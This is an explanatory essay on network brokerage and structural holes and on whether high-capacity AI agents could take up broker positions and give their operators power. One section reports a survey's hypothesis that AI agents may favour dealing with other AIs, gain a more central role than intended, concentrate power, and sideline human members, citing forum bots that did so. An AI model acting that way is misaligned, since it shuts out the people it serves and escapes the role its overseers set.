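# How high-capacity AI agents could change who communicates with whom and who controls the links between groups

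## What are communication capacity and brokerage, and why might AI agents change them?

Brokerage means connecting people or groups who have no direct contact with each other. Recruiters, wholesalers and estate agents do this, as does a colleague who knows someone in every department. Sociologists and economists have long studied who ends up in such positions and what the positions are worth. One limit on brokers is the time it takes to keep up each contact.

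AI agents may loosen that limit. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that sends messages and takes actions for a user or an organisation. Whoever runs the agent and sets its instructions is its operator. An operator can start many copies of an agent, and each copy answers almost at once, so together they can hold many conversations in parallel. If scarce human time limits how many people and groups a broker can connect, agents could occupy places between groups that no person could fill, and their operators could gain power from it. No study has yet measured the whole chain from capacity to brokerage to power.

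### Gaps, and the people who span them

A network consists of nodes, which may be people, firms or AI agents, and the links between them, such as working relationships or messaging channels. A node's degree is the number of links it has. Degree alone is a poor guide to a node's position because it doesn't show whether those links reach different groups. An accountant with thirty links inside the accounts department may hear the same news thirty times, while a colleague with one link in each of five departments hears five kinds of news.

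The sociologist Ronald Burt calls the gap between two such groups a structural hole. *The Network Structure of Social Capital* (Burt, 2000) stresses that people on either side of a hole may know the others exist but are busy with their own affairs, so information circulates within each group and reaches the other late or not at all. A broker (or intermediary) is a participant with links to both sides. Burt credits brokers with two advantages. They hear more varied information and hear it earlier, and they have a say in whether the two sides come together and whose interests are served when they do.

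A broker can link two groups without introducing their members to each other. *Reinforced structural holes* (Burt, 2015) opens with a hostess who brings together two guests from separate circles, but Burt suspects that brokers usually learn something on one side and sell it on the other. Some brokers profit because the two sides never talk.

### Measuring a position

Researchers have several ways to put a number on all this, and the numbers can disagree. Betweenness, which Linton Freeman proposed in 1977, counts how many shortest paths between other participants run through a given one:

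$$C_B(v)=\sum_{s<t}\frac{\sigma_{st}(v)}{\sigma_{st}}$$

Here $\sigma_{st}$ is the number of shortest paths between $s$ and $t$, and $\sigma_{st}(v)$ is the number of those paths that pass through $v$. So if two strangers have three mutual friends, each friend gets a third of a point for that pair. *Let There Be Claws* (2026), a study of the AI agents on the social network Moltbook, uses the same formula and divides the result by the number of possible pairs so that networks of different sizes can be compared.

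Burt's own measure, constraint, runs the other way: a low score means more chances to broker. In the notation of the network-analysis software igraph, the constraint on participant $i$ is

$$C_i=\sum_{j}\Big(p_{ij}+\sum_{q}p_{iq}\,p_{qj}\Big)^2$$

where $j$ runs over $i$'s contacts and $q$ over $i$'s other contacts. The term $p_{ij}$ is the share of $i$'s contact that goes directly to $j$. The inner sum adds the hold that $j$ has on $i$ in a roundabout way, through people they both know. Squaring gives extra weight to dependence on a single contact. The score normally lies between 0 and 1, although Burt notes that it can exceed 1 in very small, dense networks.

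Economists ask whether two parties could manage without the broker at all. Goyal and Vega-Redondo (2005), in *Structural holes in social networks*, call a participant essential for a pair if it lies on every path between them. In their model, each connected pair produces one unit of value, which the two parties split equally with the $e$ essential intermediaries between them, so each gets $1/(e+2)$. The intermediaries' share is the intermediation rent. Non-essential intermediaries get nothing, because the model assumes that competition between alternative routes eliminates their rent. Cabau and Tenev (2026), in *Bridging Network Gaps Under Limited Perception*, equivalently count the pairs for which a participant is essential by removing it and seeing how many pairs lose contact.

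### A network of seven

Suppose six people form two triangles, ABC and DEF, and each person is linked to the other two in their triangle. A seventh participant, X, is linked only to A and D, and there is no other route between the triangles.

Each of the three people on one side can reach each of the three on the other only through X, so X is essential for nine pairs and has a betweenness of 9. A has a betweenness of 8, since A stands between B and C on one side and X, D, E and F on the other. D also scores 8. X has a higher betweenness than A despite having a lower degree, because X has two links and A has three.

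Constraint gives a similar result here. X divides its contact equally between A and D, who have no link with each other, so its constraint is $0.5^2+0.5^2=0.50$. B also has only two contacts, A and C, but they are linked to each other. A's hold on B is therefore ½ directly plus ½ × ½ through C, or ¾. C's hold on B is ½ directly plus ½ × ⅓ through A, or ⅔. Squaring and adding these gives B a constraint of 1.01. Burt warns that scores can exceed 1 in small networks.

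In Goyal and Vega-Redondo's scheme, X would collect about 2.13 units of rent before paying for its links: a third of a unit from the pair A and D, a quarter from each of four pairs, and a fifth from each of the remaining four. X gets a fifth from each of those last pairs because an exchange between, say, B and E needs A and D as well as X, and all five take a share.

Now B and E meet and form a link.

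| Participant | Betweenness, before | after | Essential for, before | after | Constraint, before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 2 | 9 pairs | none | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A, D | 8 | 2.5 | 8 pairs | none | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| B, E | 0 | 4 | none | none | 1.01 | 0.56 |
| C, F | 0 | 0 | none | none | 1.01 | 0.89 |

X is still on the only shortest path between A and D, and on half of the shortest paths for each of two other pairs, so its betweenness is 2. It is no longer essential for anyone, however, so its rent in the model falls from 2.13 to zero. This change came from a single link between two people who had no direct dealings with X. A link that lets two parties reach each other without a given broker is a bypass link.

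X's constraint, however, stays at 0.50, because it is calculated from X's direct contacts, and A and D still have no link with each other. Someone tracking only X's constraint would miss the change. Burt acknowledges that researchers typically compute constraint from direct contacts but often compute betweenness across a whole population. A recent critique, *Reassessing Constraint’s Meaning*, argues that constraint almost exclusively captures features of pairwise ties, so it does not reliably support the theory of structural holes. Constraint may also be less practical for studying networks of AI agents. *Let There Be Claws* relies on betweenness because the agents it covers commented so sparsely, and answered each other so rarely, that constraint would hardly have distinguished them.

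The brokers themselves may be no better informed. Cabau and Tenev model participants who can see the network only up to a certain distance from themselves. In a line of five, the middle participant is an essential link for four pairs, and each of its two neighbours is essential for three. But if each sees only its direct contacts, all three believe they are the sole intermediary. With the same limited view, X would make this mistake after B and E had met. It would have to see two steps away to notice the new route.

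### What goes into communication capacity

Communication capacity covers how many links a participant can maintain, how often it makes contact, and how much it can exchange over each link. A participant can be high on one of these measures and low on another.

The best evidence that people can maintain only a limited number of ties comes from telephone records. In *Limited communication capacity unveils strategies for human interaction* (2013), Miritello, Lara and colleagues followed about 20 million users of one mobile operator over 19 months. They estimated how many ties each person had active at any one moment, rather than counting everyone the person had ever called. Over seven months, the average user formed about eight new reciprocated ties and let about eight lapse, and the number of active ties barely changed. A person can therefore change contacts often without being able to maintain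 many at once. *Communication dynamics in finite capacity social networks* (2012), a study of email traffic, puts the limit at roughly 150 to 250 active relations per person.

Contact rate is how often a participant meets or messages others in a given time. It affects who hears information first, but not betweenness as researchers commonly compute it, because a link used daily and a link used yearly both count as one step. Answering faster therefore does not change an agent's betweenness unless the speed attracts new links or causes others to drop old ones.

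In *The Diversity-Bandwidth Trade-off*, Aral and Van Alstyne (2011) call the volume that passes over each link "channel bandwidth". They argue that people with more diverse networks have lower bandwidth with each contact, because they interact less often and exchange less when they do. They tested this on email from an executive recruiting firm. A human broker may therefore end up with less new information than someone who talks all day within a close-knit group, despite having wider reach.

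*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) points out that machines with a fixed protocol, such as servers in a data centre, can exchange far more per second than human language allows. But servers do not have to work out what the other side wants, so an agent that negotiates a contract in ordinary language may gain much less. People's time also limits how much an agent can communicate with them. An agent that could hold a million conversations with people would still have to find a million people who are free to talk. The human limit disappears on both sides only when agents communicate with each other.

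### The concern about rewired networks

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a survey of what could go wrong when many AI agents interact, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) expect networks to change in three ways as AI nodes replace human ones. Networks may become much larger, because operators can duplicate software quickly and cheaply. Interactions may become much faster. Connections may become much denser, because general-purpose agents can deal with many kinds of partner.

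Hammond and colleagues also describe what they call network rewiring. AI agents may come to interact more with other AIs than with humans because AIs are available, respond quickly, are compatible, cost less, or benefit from outright bias, for which they cite several experiments. They liken the pattern to preferential attachment, the tendency of new links to go to participants who already have many. They warn that it could give AI systems "a more critical and central role than intended" and distribute resources or power unequally. Small shifts in individual connections can also add up until the behaviour of the whole network changes abruptly.

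Their one real-world case of rewiring is small, and they call it harmless. Bots meant to improve the discussion in an online forum began talking to each other and sidelined the human members. The case shows that people can lose their place in a conversation, but it isn't an example of a bot in a broker's position.

The argument is a hypothesis, and parts of it are in tension. Denser connections weaken brokers, as the link between B and E showed, and in a network where everyone is linked to everyone else, betweenness is zero for all. One of Hammond and colleagues' examples of sudden change is a global trade network in which cheap dealings between AIs create many new connections between sellers and buyers. Some of those connections would presumably cut out a middleman. A preference for AI partners also differs from preferential attachment in the usual sense. If agents favour AIs as a class,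 the likely result is a tight cluster of agents, none of which has to be an intermediary. For one agent to become a broker, links must go to that agent in particular, and the parties it connects must lack another way to reach each other.

Hammond and colleagues leave this question open. They recommend that researchers monitor how central AI nodes become and simulate whether agents attach to each other preferentially. The question was still open in 2026, when the Cooperative AI Foundation said in *The Science of Agent Networks* that it wanted to fund work including models of how interaction patterns affect the behaviour of agent populations.

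### More capacity for whom?

The effect depends heavily on whether communication capacity rises for a few participants or for everyone, which the general argument leaves vague. The two cases produce opposite results in the seven-node network.

Suppose only X gains capacity and uses it to link directly to all six others. X is still essential for the same nine pairs, but A and D are no longer needed as intermediaries, and their betweenness drops from 8 to zero. In Goyal and Vega-Redondo's scheme, X no longer has to share with them, so it collects a third of a unit from each of the nine pairs. Its rent rises from 2.13 to 3 units, before subtracting the cost of the extra links. X's betweenness doesn't reflect this gain, because it is 9 in both cases.

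Suppose instead that all seven gain capacity and that each links to whomever it likes. A single tie between B and E would end X's rent. Burt similarly expected that, among people, the gains from spanning a hole would shrink as others bridged it, and eventually disappear.

*Agentic Inequality* (2025) argues that actors will differ in whether they have agents, how good those agents are, and how many they can run. The number of agents is the closest of these to communication capacity. The paper also distinguishes access to an AI model from access to a working agent, which needs additional software and infrastructure. In October 2025, only a few providers controlled much of that software and infrastructure. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites early evidence that weaker agents predictably lose in negotiations with stronger ones. However, this evidence concerns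 bargaining skill rather than brokerage, since a participant can bargain badly without a broker in between.

For the general case, the same paper argues that agents that people control could do much to reduce the great power that online platforms already have over their users. A user's agent could find and maintain the direct links that the user never had time for. But greater capacity only makes it feasible to bypass an intermediary. If everyone's agent uses the same convenient intermediary, or runs on one of a few shared models, most traffic could still pass through a handful of nodes even after a general rise in capacity.

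## What do human brokers gain, and how does limited capacity hold them back?

An operator can gain power by placing agents between groups only if those positions are worth having. Human brokers tend to have better-regarded ideas than their colleagues, better promotion prospects and, in senior jobs, higher pay. It is less clear how much of this comes from the position itself, or how much more brokers could gain if they had more time.

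### The supply-chain managers

In *Structural Holes and Good Ideas*, Burt (2004) studied the 673 managers who ran the supply chain of a large American electronics company in 2001. A web survey asked each manager to suggest one change that would improve the supply chain, name anyone they had discussed the idea with, and name the people with whom they most often discussed the supply chain. It also asked how often those people talked to each other. From the 455 replies, Burt calculated each manager's constraint on a scale up to 100, counting as a contact anyone the manager named or who named the manager.

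Brokers had many gaps to bridge between business units. Among the 89 most senior people, only 15 of 514 discussion links ran directly from one unit to another. The others stayed inside a unit or ran to headquarters.

Two senior managers judged the ideas on a scale of 1 to 5 without seeing who had written them. The third of managers with the lowest constraint had the most chances to broker. Their ideas averaged 2.4, and both judges dismissed 14% of them. In the third with the highest constraint, ideas averaged 1.5 and both judges dismissed 43%. Higher-ranking and better-educated managers also had better-rated ideas, but those differences disappeared once Burt compared managers with similar constraint.

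Pay followed the pattern only near the top. Directors and vice-presidents earned about $690 less for each extra point of constraint, after Burt allowed for rank, role, age, education, business unit and location. For senior managers, one level down, the difference was about $220 a point, and for the most junior managers it was negligible. Burt attributes this to senior people having more say in what their jobs involve. Lower constraint went with better promotion prospects at every level. In Burt's model, a manager with a constraint of 10 had a 68% chance of a promotion or an above-average raise in the following year, compared with 28% for a manager with a constraint of 100.

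Burt writes that the association "cannot be causal", because networks do not act and people do. A more ordinary reason for caution is that nobody assigned the managers to their networks, so talent or ambition may have brought some of them both varied contacts and good pay. The promotions came after the survey, so they did not create the networks, but colleagues may already have been seeking out people on their way up. Both judges ran large business units and had to coordinate with others, so they may also have favoured the kind of idea that brokers produce. Burt accepts that only an experiment could settle that point.

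One of the strongest results is partly a product of the method. Managers with high constraint were much more likely to offer no idea, which Burt interprets as a sign that they had learned to keep quiet. But the managers who offered no idea were the ones who had not completed the survey, so they had also named no contacts, and Burt gave anyone without a recorded contact the maximum constraint score of 100.

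### Bridging gaps, or just knowing more people?

More fundamentally, constraint may not measure brokerage at all. Part of the score is the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared shares of time a person spends with each contact. Someone who divides their time equally among five people scores 5 × 0.2² = 0.20 on this index, and someone with ten equal contacts scores 0.10, whether or not the contacts know each other. Only the remaining terms in constraint, which grow with the links among the contacts, relate to structural holes.

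*Reassessing Constraint's Meaning* splits the constraint score into seven terms and calculates them for every node in about 84,000 simulated networks. In networks of more than 100 nodes with ties of equal strength, the term for the number of contacts accounted for about 110% of the variation in constraint. The figure can exceed 100% because other terms offset part of it. The objection is that, across a whole population, the score mostly separates people with many contacts from people with few, or people who spread their contact evenly from people who depend on one partner. Constraint can still register a gap in a particular case, as in the seven-node network, where X and B each had two contacts but scored 0.50 and 1.01.

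The paper also re-runs two earlier analyses. Among investment banks, constraint and the Herfindahl index correlated at 0.99. Banks with high constraint had smaller market shares, as Burt's theory of structural holes predicts, but among banks with the same Herfindahl index, those with higher constraint had larger shares. In data on American industries that Burt had used, constraint minus the index had no significant relation to profits. The paper takes no position on whether the theory is true.

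It does not re-analyse the supply-chain managers, but the objection is clearly relevant to them. Directors and vice-presidents had 12.6 contacts on average and a constraint of 30, while the most junior managers had 3.4 contacts and a constraint of 74. Burt found that the number of colleagues who named a manager did not significantly help to predict pay or promotion once the model included rank and constraint. This only weakly answers the objection, because that number correlated with constraint at −0.77, so their effects are hard to separate.

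The recruiting-firm study by Aral and Van Alstyne offers a better one. It defines network diversity as one minus constraint. Controlling for the number of contacts reduced the link between network diversity and the variety of news a recruiter received from 0.23 to about 0.15 of a standard deviation. The study did not control for how evenly recruiters spread their messages, which is the other half of the objection.

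If the critique is right, communication capacity matters more than the theory of structural holes implies. An agent that multiplied its operator's contacts would bring much of the benefit Burt measured, without having to find a gap between groups. But the benefit would be poor evidence that the operator has power, since contacts who all know each other don't need a broker.

### Varied contacts send less

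Diverse networks have a cost, which Aral and Van Alstyne could measure because they had the content of the messages. They collected ten months of email, more than 125,000 messages, from a recruiting firm with 14 offices, and 87% of eligible staff took part. Their software turned each email into a list of keyword counts. They then measured the variety of a recruiter's incoming email in a given month as

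$$ID_i=\frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{j=1}^{N_i}\big(1-\cos(d_{ij},M_i)\big)^2$$

where $N_i$ is the number of emails that recruiter $i$ received, $d_{ij}$ is the list for the $j$th email and $M_i$ is the average of all the lists. The cosine is 1 when an email uses the keywords in the same proportions as the average and 0 when the two have no keyword in common. An inbox full of near-identical messages therefore scores close to zero. Multiplying this score by the number of emails gives what Aral and Van Alstyne call total nonredundant information, or roughly the total amount of news.

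When a recruiter's network became more diverse by one standard deviation, the number of emails received per contact fell by about 21%. This is called the diversity-bandwidth trade-off. Network diversity was linked more strongly to the variety of news a recruiter received, and emails per contact to the total amount. An increase of one standard deviation in network diversity went with increases of 0.15 standard deviations in variety and 0.07 in total news. The same increase in emails per contact went with increases of about 0.09 and 0.35.

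The 0.35 deserves less weight because total news is the number of emails multiplied by their variety, so a recruiter who gets more emails per contact scores higher almost automatically. In these data, total news correlates with the plain email count at 0.98. The measure also doesn't account for whether an email repeats what the recruiter read the month before. The 21% fall is the more reliable finding because it doesn't depend on the measure of news.

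Aral and Van Alstyne use a simple counting argument to explain when close ties bring more news. Alex has two contacts who do not know each other, and each tells him two things. Beth has two contacts who are close to each other and know the same things, and each tells her three. No contact tells the same thing twice, but one may repeat what the other has said. If each contact knows four things, Alex hears four new items. Beth hears three from her first contact and an average of 0.75 from her second, for a total of 3.75. Three changes in the conditions put Beth ahead.

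| Conditions | New items for Alex | New items for Beth |
|---|---|---|
| Each contact knows four things | 4 | 3.75 |
| Alex's two contacts share half of what they know | 3 | 3.75 |
| Each contact knows twelve things | 4 | 5.25 |
| The news changes between one conversation and the next | 4 | 6 |

Bridging ties bring less news than close ones when the contacts' information overlaps, when each contact knows about many topics, or when information goes out of date quickly. A trader who hears of a price gap from a distant acquaintance has probably heard too late, but a roofer can rely on distant acquaintances for news of work, because a roof needs repair about once in twenty years.

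In the email data, all three conditions shifted the total amount of news in the predicted direction, but none changed its variety. The researchers weighted their measure of each condition by the number of messages, so email volume confounds this test too, and the counting argument is more convincing than the regressions.

The same trade-off appeared in a different company. *Unpacking Novelty*, a working paper by Aral and Dhillon that preceded their 2023 article *What (Exactly) Is Novelty in Networks?*, analysed twelve months of email at a medium-sized digital media firm. It examined each tie separately and added a measure of uniqueness, which is how much one contact's information differs from what all the others send. Close ties delivered more variety and more total news, while bridging ties delivered the most unique information. Over the whole year, the diversity of a person's network was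 the dominant structural factor in how much novel information they accumulated.

### News or control?

Burt's idea ratings are evidence that brokers gain from access to information. A manager who knows how another unit buys its parts can suggest something that seems new to their own unit. Pay and promotion are weaker evidence of this, since brokers could also earn them by controlling who deals with whom.

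The recruiting data make it possible to partly separate the benefit of receiving more news from the other benefits of a diverse network. Aral and Van Alstyne found that one standard deviation more total news went with about $2,900 more revenue per recruiter per month and projects finishing about 12 days sooner. One standard deviation more network diversity went with projects about 16 days shorter, and still about 14 days shorter after allowing for the amount of news recruiters received. Most of the advantage of diversity must therefore have come from something other than the news they measured. Aral and Van Alstyne suggest better support, more power or more influence in the firm. They observed none of these directly, and their measure of news did not capture anything a recruiter learned by phone. They make no causal claim, because the best performers may simply attract information.

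Burt concluded in 2007 that second-hand brokerage, which means having well-connected colleagues, often has little or no value. Chicago Booth's *Neighbor Networks*, an article on his later research, raises this as a different problem for the information account. If brokers benefit because news reaches them, their colleagues should benefit too, since brokers could pass the news on. The article links brokers' rewards to abilities that people develop through exposure to different ideas and behaviour. *Reassessing Constraint’s Meaning* disputes Burt's test. He measured second-hand brokerage by averaging the constraint of a person's contacts, so he may again have measured mainly how many contacts those contacts had.

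How much an operator would gain from an AI agent depends on which of these explanations is right. If brokers benefit from the news they hear, an agent can collect it and pass it on, but if they benefit from what they learn by dealing with unfamiliar groups, an operator who reads a daily summary may gain much less. Control would be the easiest benefit to transfer, because an operator could profit from an agent's decisions about which introductions to make without learning anything about either side.

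### Why people don't bridge more gaps

Limited time seems to be one reason why bridging ties carry less traffic. Miritello and colleagues found steady turnover in people's contacts in phone records, so a person who reaches out to a new group usually drops a tie somewhere else. This turnover may also reduce the news they receive, because Aral and Dhillon found that people who kept the same contacts received more new information over time. A participant who could add ties without dropping any would avoid that loss.

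But the recruiting data suggest that time is not the only limit. If it were, recruiters with more contacts would have exchanged fewer emails with each. Aral and Van Alstyne found that, up to about the average network size, recruiters with more contacts also received more emails from each. Emails per contact began to fall only in larger networks. This change from rising to falling appeared only when the researchers compared different recruiters, not when they followed the same recruiter from month to month.

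Much of the difference comes from the relationship between the broker and the contact. People in another group have less reason to trust the broker and may want to keep valuable news for themselves. They often don't know what the broker is looking for, and the broker doesn't know what to ask. Complicated information is also harder to share with someone who has a different background. An AI agent that can keep writing messages removes the limit on the broker's time, but that alone does not make a distant contact more willing to confide.

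Most of the supply-chain managers did little bridging, even though it was visibly rewarded in their company. They mostly discussed their ideas with people they already talked to. Of the contacts with whom managers discussed an idea, 61% were the most central or second most central person in the manager's own circle. Burt infers that managers discussed ideas more to show competence and entertain familiar colleagues than to change how the business worked. Some bosses also discouraged wider thinking. One programme manager told him, "I don't want my people even thinking about alternatives". An agent whose operator tells it not to think about alternatives will also do little bridging, whatever its capacity.

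### The person at the other end

An invented example shows how much extra capacity could help. Suppose a human broker has five close ties, each of which brings 20 messages a week, and 20% of those messages contain something new. That broker receives 20 new items a week. Another broker has five ties, each to a separate group. Each tie brings only six messages a week, but half of them contain something new, so this broker receives 15 new items. The broker with close ties hears more new information, as in Beth's case.

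Now suppose an agent takes over the five diverse ties and raises each to 20 messages a week. If half of the messages still contain something new, the agent would escape the trade-off and collect 50 new items a week, more than three times as many as the human broker.

This result depends on the contacts writing 20 messages each, which the agent can't control. If the contacts are busy and can each write only six useful replies a week, the agent gets 5 × 6 × ½ = 15 new items, the same as before, however many messages it sends. The same happens if they can write more but can't read more, because they won't answer questions they haven't seen. Extra messages may even make things worse if the contacts start to ignore the agent.

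The contacts may also run out of things to say. The figure of 50 assumes that the fifteenth message in a week is as likely to contain news as the third. If each contact comes across only five new things a week, the agent can collect at most 25, even if the contacts have unlimited time to write. Higher capacity on a tie helps most when the contact knows a great deal or the news changes quickly, the same conditions that favoured Beth.

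If everyone has an agent, contacts' attention becomes even scarcer. Suppose each contact can write 30 replies a week and used to give six to each of five brokers. Ten brokers with agents now compete for those 30 replies. If each contact shares them equally, a broker gets three replies per tie. With five ties, that yields 7.5 new items a week, half of what a human broker got before. In practice, people would probably favor brokers they already know and trust, which would protect established brokers against newcomers with faster agents.

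A contact's own agent could answer at once from its operator's files and calendar, which might make it possible to get the 50 items. But the agent could pass on only information that someone has written down and that its operator lets it share. Someone may have heard a rumour that a client is about to change supplier and never written it down, and getting it still takes a few minutes of that person's time.

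The broker's operator can also read only so much. In the recruiting firm, Aral and Van Alstyne found that more news improved performance only up to about the average amount. Beyond that, revenue fell as news increased, and they suggest that recruiters either had no use for the excess or could not process it. An agent that filters the news could raise that threshold, but the operator would then depend on the agent's judgement of what is worth reading.

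## When does the free choice of links produce a single central broker?

If a position between groups is profitable, other people will want it too, and those who pay the broker will look for a way around them. Burt expected this competition to erode the broker's advantage. But in some of economists' mathematical models where participants choose their own links, one participant ends up connecting all the others. The outcome depends mainly on the cost of a link and on whether the participant in the middle can charge for passing things on.

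### A centre that earns less than everyone else

Jackson and Wolinsky (1996), in *A Strategic Model of Social and Economic Networks*, began with people who simply benefit from being in touch. In their connections model, a direct contact is worth $\delta$, a number between 0 and 1. A contact two steps away is worth $\delta^2$, and so on. Each link costs $c$ to both people who share it. Person $i$ therefore receives

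$$u_i=\sum_{j\neq i}\delta^{t_{ij}}-c\,\eta_i$$

where $t_{ij}$ is the number of links on the shortest path from $i$ to $j$ and $\eta_i$ is $i$'s degree. Two people must agree before they can form a link, but either can cut it alone. Jackson and Wolinsky call a network pairwise stable if nobody gains by cutting a link and no two people would agree to add one.

In a star of ten people with $\delta = 0.5$ and $c = 0.4$, the person in the centre has nine direct contacts, each worth 0.1 after subtracting $c$, for a total of 0.9. Each of the others has one direct contact, also worth 0.1, and reaches eight people at two steps, each worth 0.25, for a total of 2.1. The star is pairwise stable, even though the person in the centre gets less than anyone else.

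If a link costs 0.6 instead, the star still gives the ten people the largest possible total. But each link now costs the centre more than it brings in, so the centre would cut them all. The centre gets nothing for passing on other people's messages. That may fit a helpful colleague, but recruiters and wholesalers are paid for acting as go-betweens.

### Letting the middle charge

Goyal and Vega-Redondo add the cut. They divide each pair's unit of value as in the seven-node example, so a participant's payoff is

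$$\Pi_i=\sum_{j}\frac{1}{e(i,j)+2}+\sum_{j<k}\frac{I_i(j,k)}{e(j,k)+2}-c\,\eta_i$$

The first sum runs over everyone $i$ can reach, and $e(i,j)$ is the number of essential intermediaries between $i$ and $j$. The second sum, $i$'s intermediation rent, runs over pairs of other people, and $I_i(j,k)$ is 1 if $i$ is essential for that pair and 0 if not. The last term is the cost of $i$'s links. A new link can therefore benefit $i$ by letting $i$ reach more people, collect rent or avoid paying rent to someone else.

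With ten people and a link cost of 0.4, the centre of a star earns half a unit from each of its nine contacts and a third of a unit from each of the 36 pairs it connects. Subtracting the cost of its nine links leaves 4.5 + 12 − 3.6 = 12.9. Each of the others earns half a unit from its exchange with the centre and a third from each of its exchanges with the other eight. Subtracting 0.4 for its one link leaves about 2.77.

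If the same ten people form a cycle, each has links to two neighbours. Any two people can reach each other in either direction around the cycle, so nobody is essential and nobody collects rent. Each earns 9 × ½ − 0.8 = 3.7.

All ten together earn 37.8 in the star and 37.0 in the cycle, because the star has one fewer link and each link costs 0.8. But the centre earns 9.2 more than in the cycle, and the other nine each earn 0.93 less. The gap between the centre and the others widens as the population grows, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of people. In a star of a hundred with the same link cost, the centre would earn about 1,627 and each of the others about 33.

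### How a cycle turns into a star

The cycle is pairwise stable too. An extra link would bring nobody any income, and anyone who cut a link would end up at the end of a line and have to pay intermediaries for almost every exchange. To choose between the two networks, Goyal and Vega-Redondo also let two people form a link with each other and cut any of their other links at the same time. A network is a bilateral equilibrium if no single person and no pair can profitably change it in this way. Their main result uses a strict version, which also rules out networks that someone could change without loss.

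In the cycle of ten, two people on opposite sides can link to each other and each drop one old link so that the cycle becomes a line with them in the middle. They now pay intermediaries to reach some people, but they collect more than they pay, so each person's payoff rises from 3.70 to 5.30.

The line does not last either. A player at the end earns 1.53 but would earn 2.00 by replacing their one link with a link to a middle player. The middle player also gains, going from 5.30 to 6.66 even after the deduction for a third link, because the newcomer now reaches everyone else through that player. Others on the edge have the same reason to move closer, and the moves end in a star.

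| Ten people, link cost 0.4 | Best-placed | Worst-placed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle | 3.70 | 3.70 | 37.0 |
| Line | 5.30 | 1.53 | 37.8 |
| Star | 12.90 | 2.77 | 37.8 |

The same arithmetic gives a reason for preferential attachment. If an eleventh person joins the star by linking to the centre, the newcomer and the centre each gain 3.5 units before costs. The newcomer would gain only 2.83 by linking to someone on the edge. Goyal and Vega-Redondo prove that whenever a link is the only connection between two parts of a network, it is worth the same to the people at both ends.

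For large populations, the star is provably the only strict bilateral equilibrium when a link costs between 1/6 and 1/2. Above 1/2, a network with no links is also an equilibrium, because the first link would earn each side only half a unit, less than it costs. Above $1/2+(n-2)/6$, which is 1.83 for ten people, the empty network is the only equilibrium. In small populations, the star is still an equilibrium over the same range and the cycle still is not, but the proof doesn't rule out every mixture of the two.

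The two people whose move breaks the cycle must also trust each other. If one keeps both old links after the other has dropped a link, the first earns 7.33 and the second gets 2.65, which is less than either had in the cycle. Goyal and Vega-Redondo show that a large cycle can survive if people accept only deals that neither side would then break. They consider it fragile because accidentally losing one link turns it into a line, which can become a star. A star that loses a link forms again if links cost more than 5/12. At lower costs, including the 0.4 used here, they expect the network to switch back and forth between star and cycle.

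### What a bypass is worth

When two people on the edge of a star exchange through the centre, all three get a third of a unit each. If the two link directly, each gets a half, a gain of 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. They will not form the link if its cost to each of them, $c$, is more than 1/6. The link creates no new value, so the pair would spend $2c$ only to keep the third of a unit that would otherwise go to the centre.

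If links cost less than 1/6, the star is unstable because two people can gain by linking directly and bypassing the centre. Goyal (2018) reports in *Heterogeneity and Networks* that no other network is a strict bilateral equilibrium at these costs in a large society. The first bypass makes later ones more attractive. Once two separate pairs have linked directly, a link between the pairs frees each person who builds it from paying the centre on two exchanges, so it is worth 2/6 to each of them.

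The threshold is a fraction of what the exchange is worth. Suppose a direct link would cost each side $50. If a deal is worth $600, dealing directly instead of through the broker brings each side an extra $100, so they will build the link. If the deal is worth $60, each side gains only $10, so they will stay with the broker unless they expect to trade often. The broker should therefore lose its most valuable business first as links get cheaper.

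The one-sixth figure also assumes that the centre takes an equal share. Goyal describes experiments by Choi, Galeotti and Goyal in which participants acted as intermediaries in fixed networks and posted prices for letting a good pass. A sole essential intermediary took 99% of the surplus. With two competing routes and no essential intermediary, the intermediaries together took about 5% to 28%. The assumption that competition removes the rent is therefore roughly right, but an essential intermediary can take much more than an equal share.

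But a centre that takes a larger share is easier to bypass. If it takes a share $s$ of each exchange, the two parties get $(1-s)/2$ each, and a direct link would gain each of them $s/2$ before the cost of the link. At a 99% share, that gain is 0.495, which exceeds a link cost of $c = 0.4$, so the star would break. To keep its position, the centre could take at most $2c$, or 80%. In the experiments nobody could add a link, so this limit did not apply to the intermediaries.

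### Groups are harder to hold than individuals

Brokers usually stand between groups whose members already know each other, rather than between separate individuals as in the star, and this makes a bypass far more valuable. In the network of seven, where X connects two triangles through A and D, a link between B and E gives each of them 1.02 units before costs, about six times the gain in a star, because neither has to pay A, X or D to reach anyone in the other triangle. With ten people in each group instead of three, the same link would give each of them 3.12 units.

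*Structural Holes in Social Networks with Exogenous Cliques* (Rubí-Barceló, 2017) keeps Goyal and Vega-Redondo's payoffs but puts everyone in a department whose members all have fixed links with each other. Rubí-Barceló proves that if the network of departments is large and connected, no bilateral equilibrium contains an essential intermediary, because two people can always replace some of their existing links with a link around the intermediary at no extra cost.

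Brokers survive only if people can't make such swaps and must add an extra link to bypass them. Even then, a large network has at most one essential intermediary, and it can only connect small groups to the rest, because bypassing it to reach a small group brings too little benefit to justify another link. An organisation with a few large departments should therefore be unlikely to have a lasting broker of this sort. The success of brokers among the supply-chain managers seems to contradict this, but most of those managers were not trying to bypass anyone.

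### When nobody can hold many links

In a star network of a thousand people, the person at the centre has to maintain 999 links. If everyone's limit is far below that, nobody can take that position, and Goyal and Vega-Redondo changed their view of what happens in that case.

In their 2005 draft, Goyal and Vega-Redondo argued informally that several hubs would form, each with as many links as it could manage. The hubs would be linked in a cycle, and each would be the gateway for its own followers, so payoffs would still be very unequal. Their published 2007 article replaces this argument with the opposite result, a cycle in which everyone receives the same payoff. When nobody can hold many links, a network without a cycle has long paths, so people who are far apart link directly to avoid paying a series of intermediaries.

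The published version is the one to follow. Linked hubs are vulnerable, as an example with twelve people shows. Three hubs are linked in a triangle, and each has three followers. If two followers of different hubs link to each other, each gains a full unit before costs, because each can bypass their own hub by going through the other follower. Two followers in a single star would each gain only 1/6, because they still need the centre to reach everyone else. The followers of the linked hubs also have plenty of unused capacity, since each has only one link.

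The cycle's equality is less secure than the published result may suggest. A limit on links does not prevent the swap that turned the cycle of ten into a line, because both people still have two links each afterwards. The cycle lasts only if people refuse such deals, perhaps because they expect the other side to cheat.

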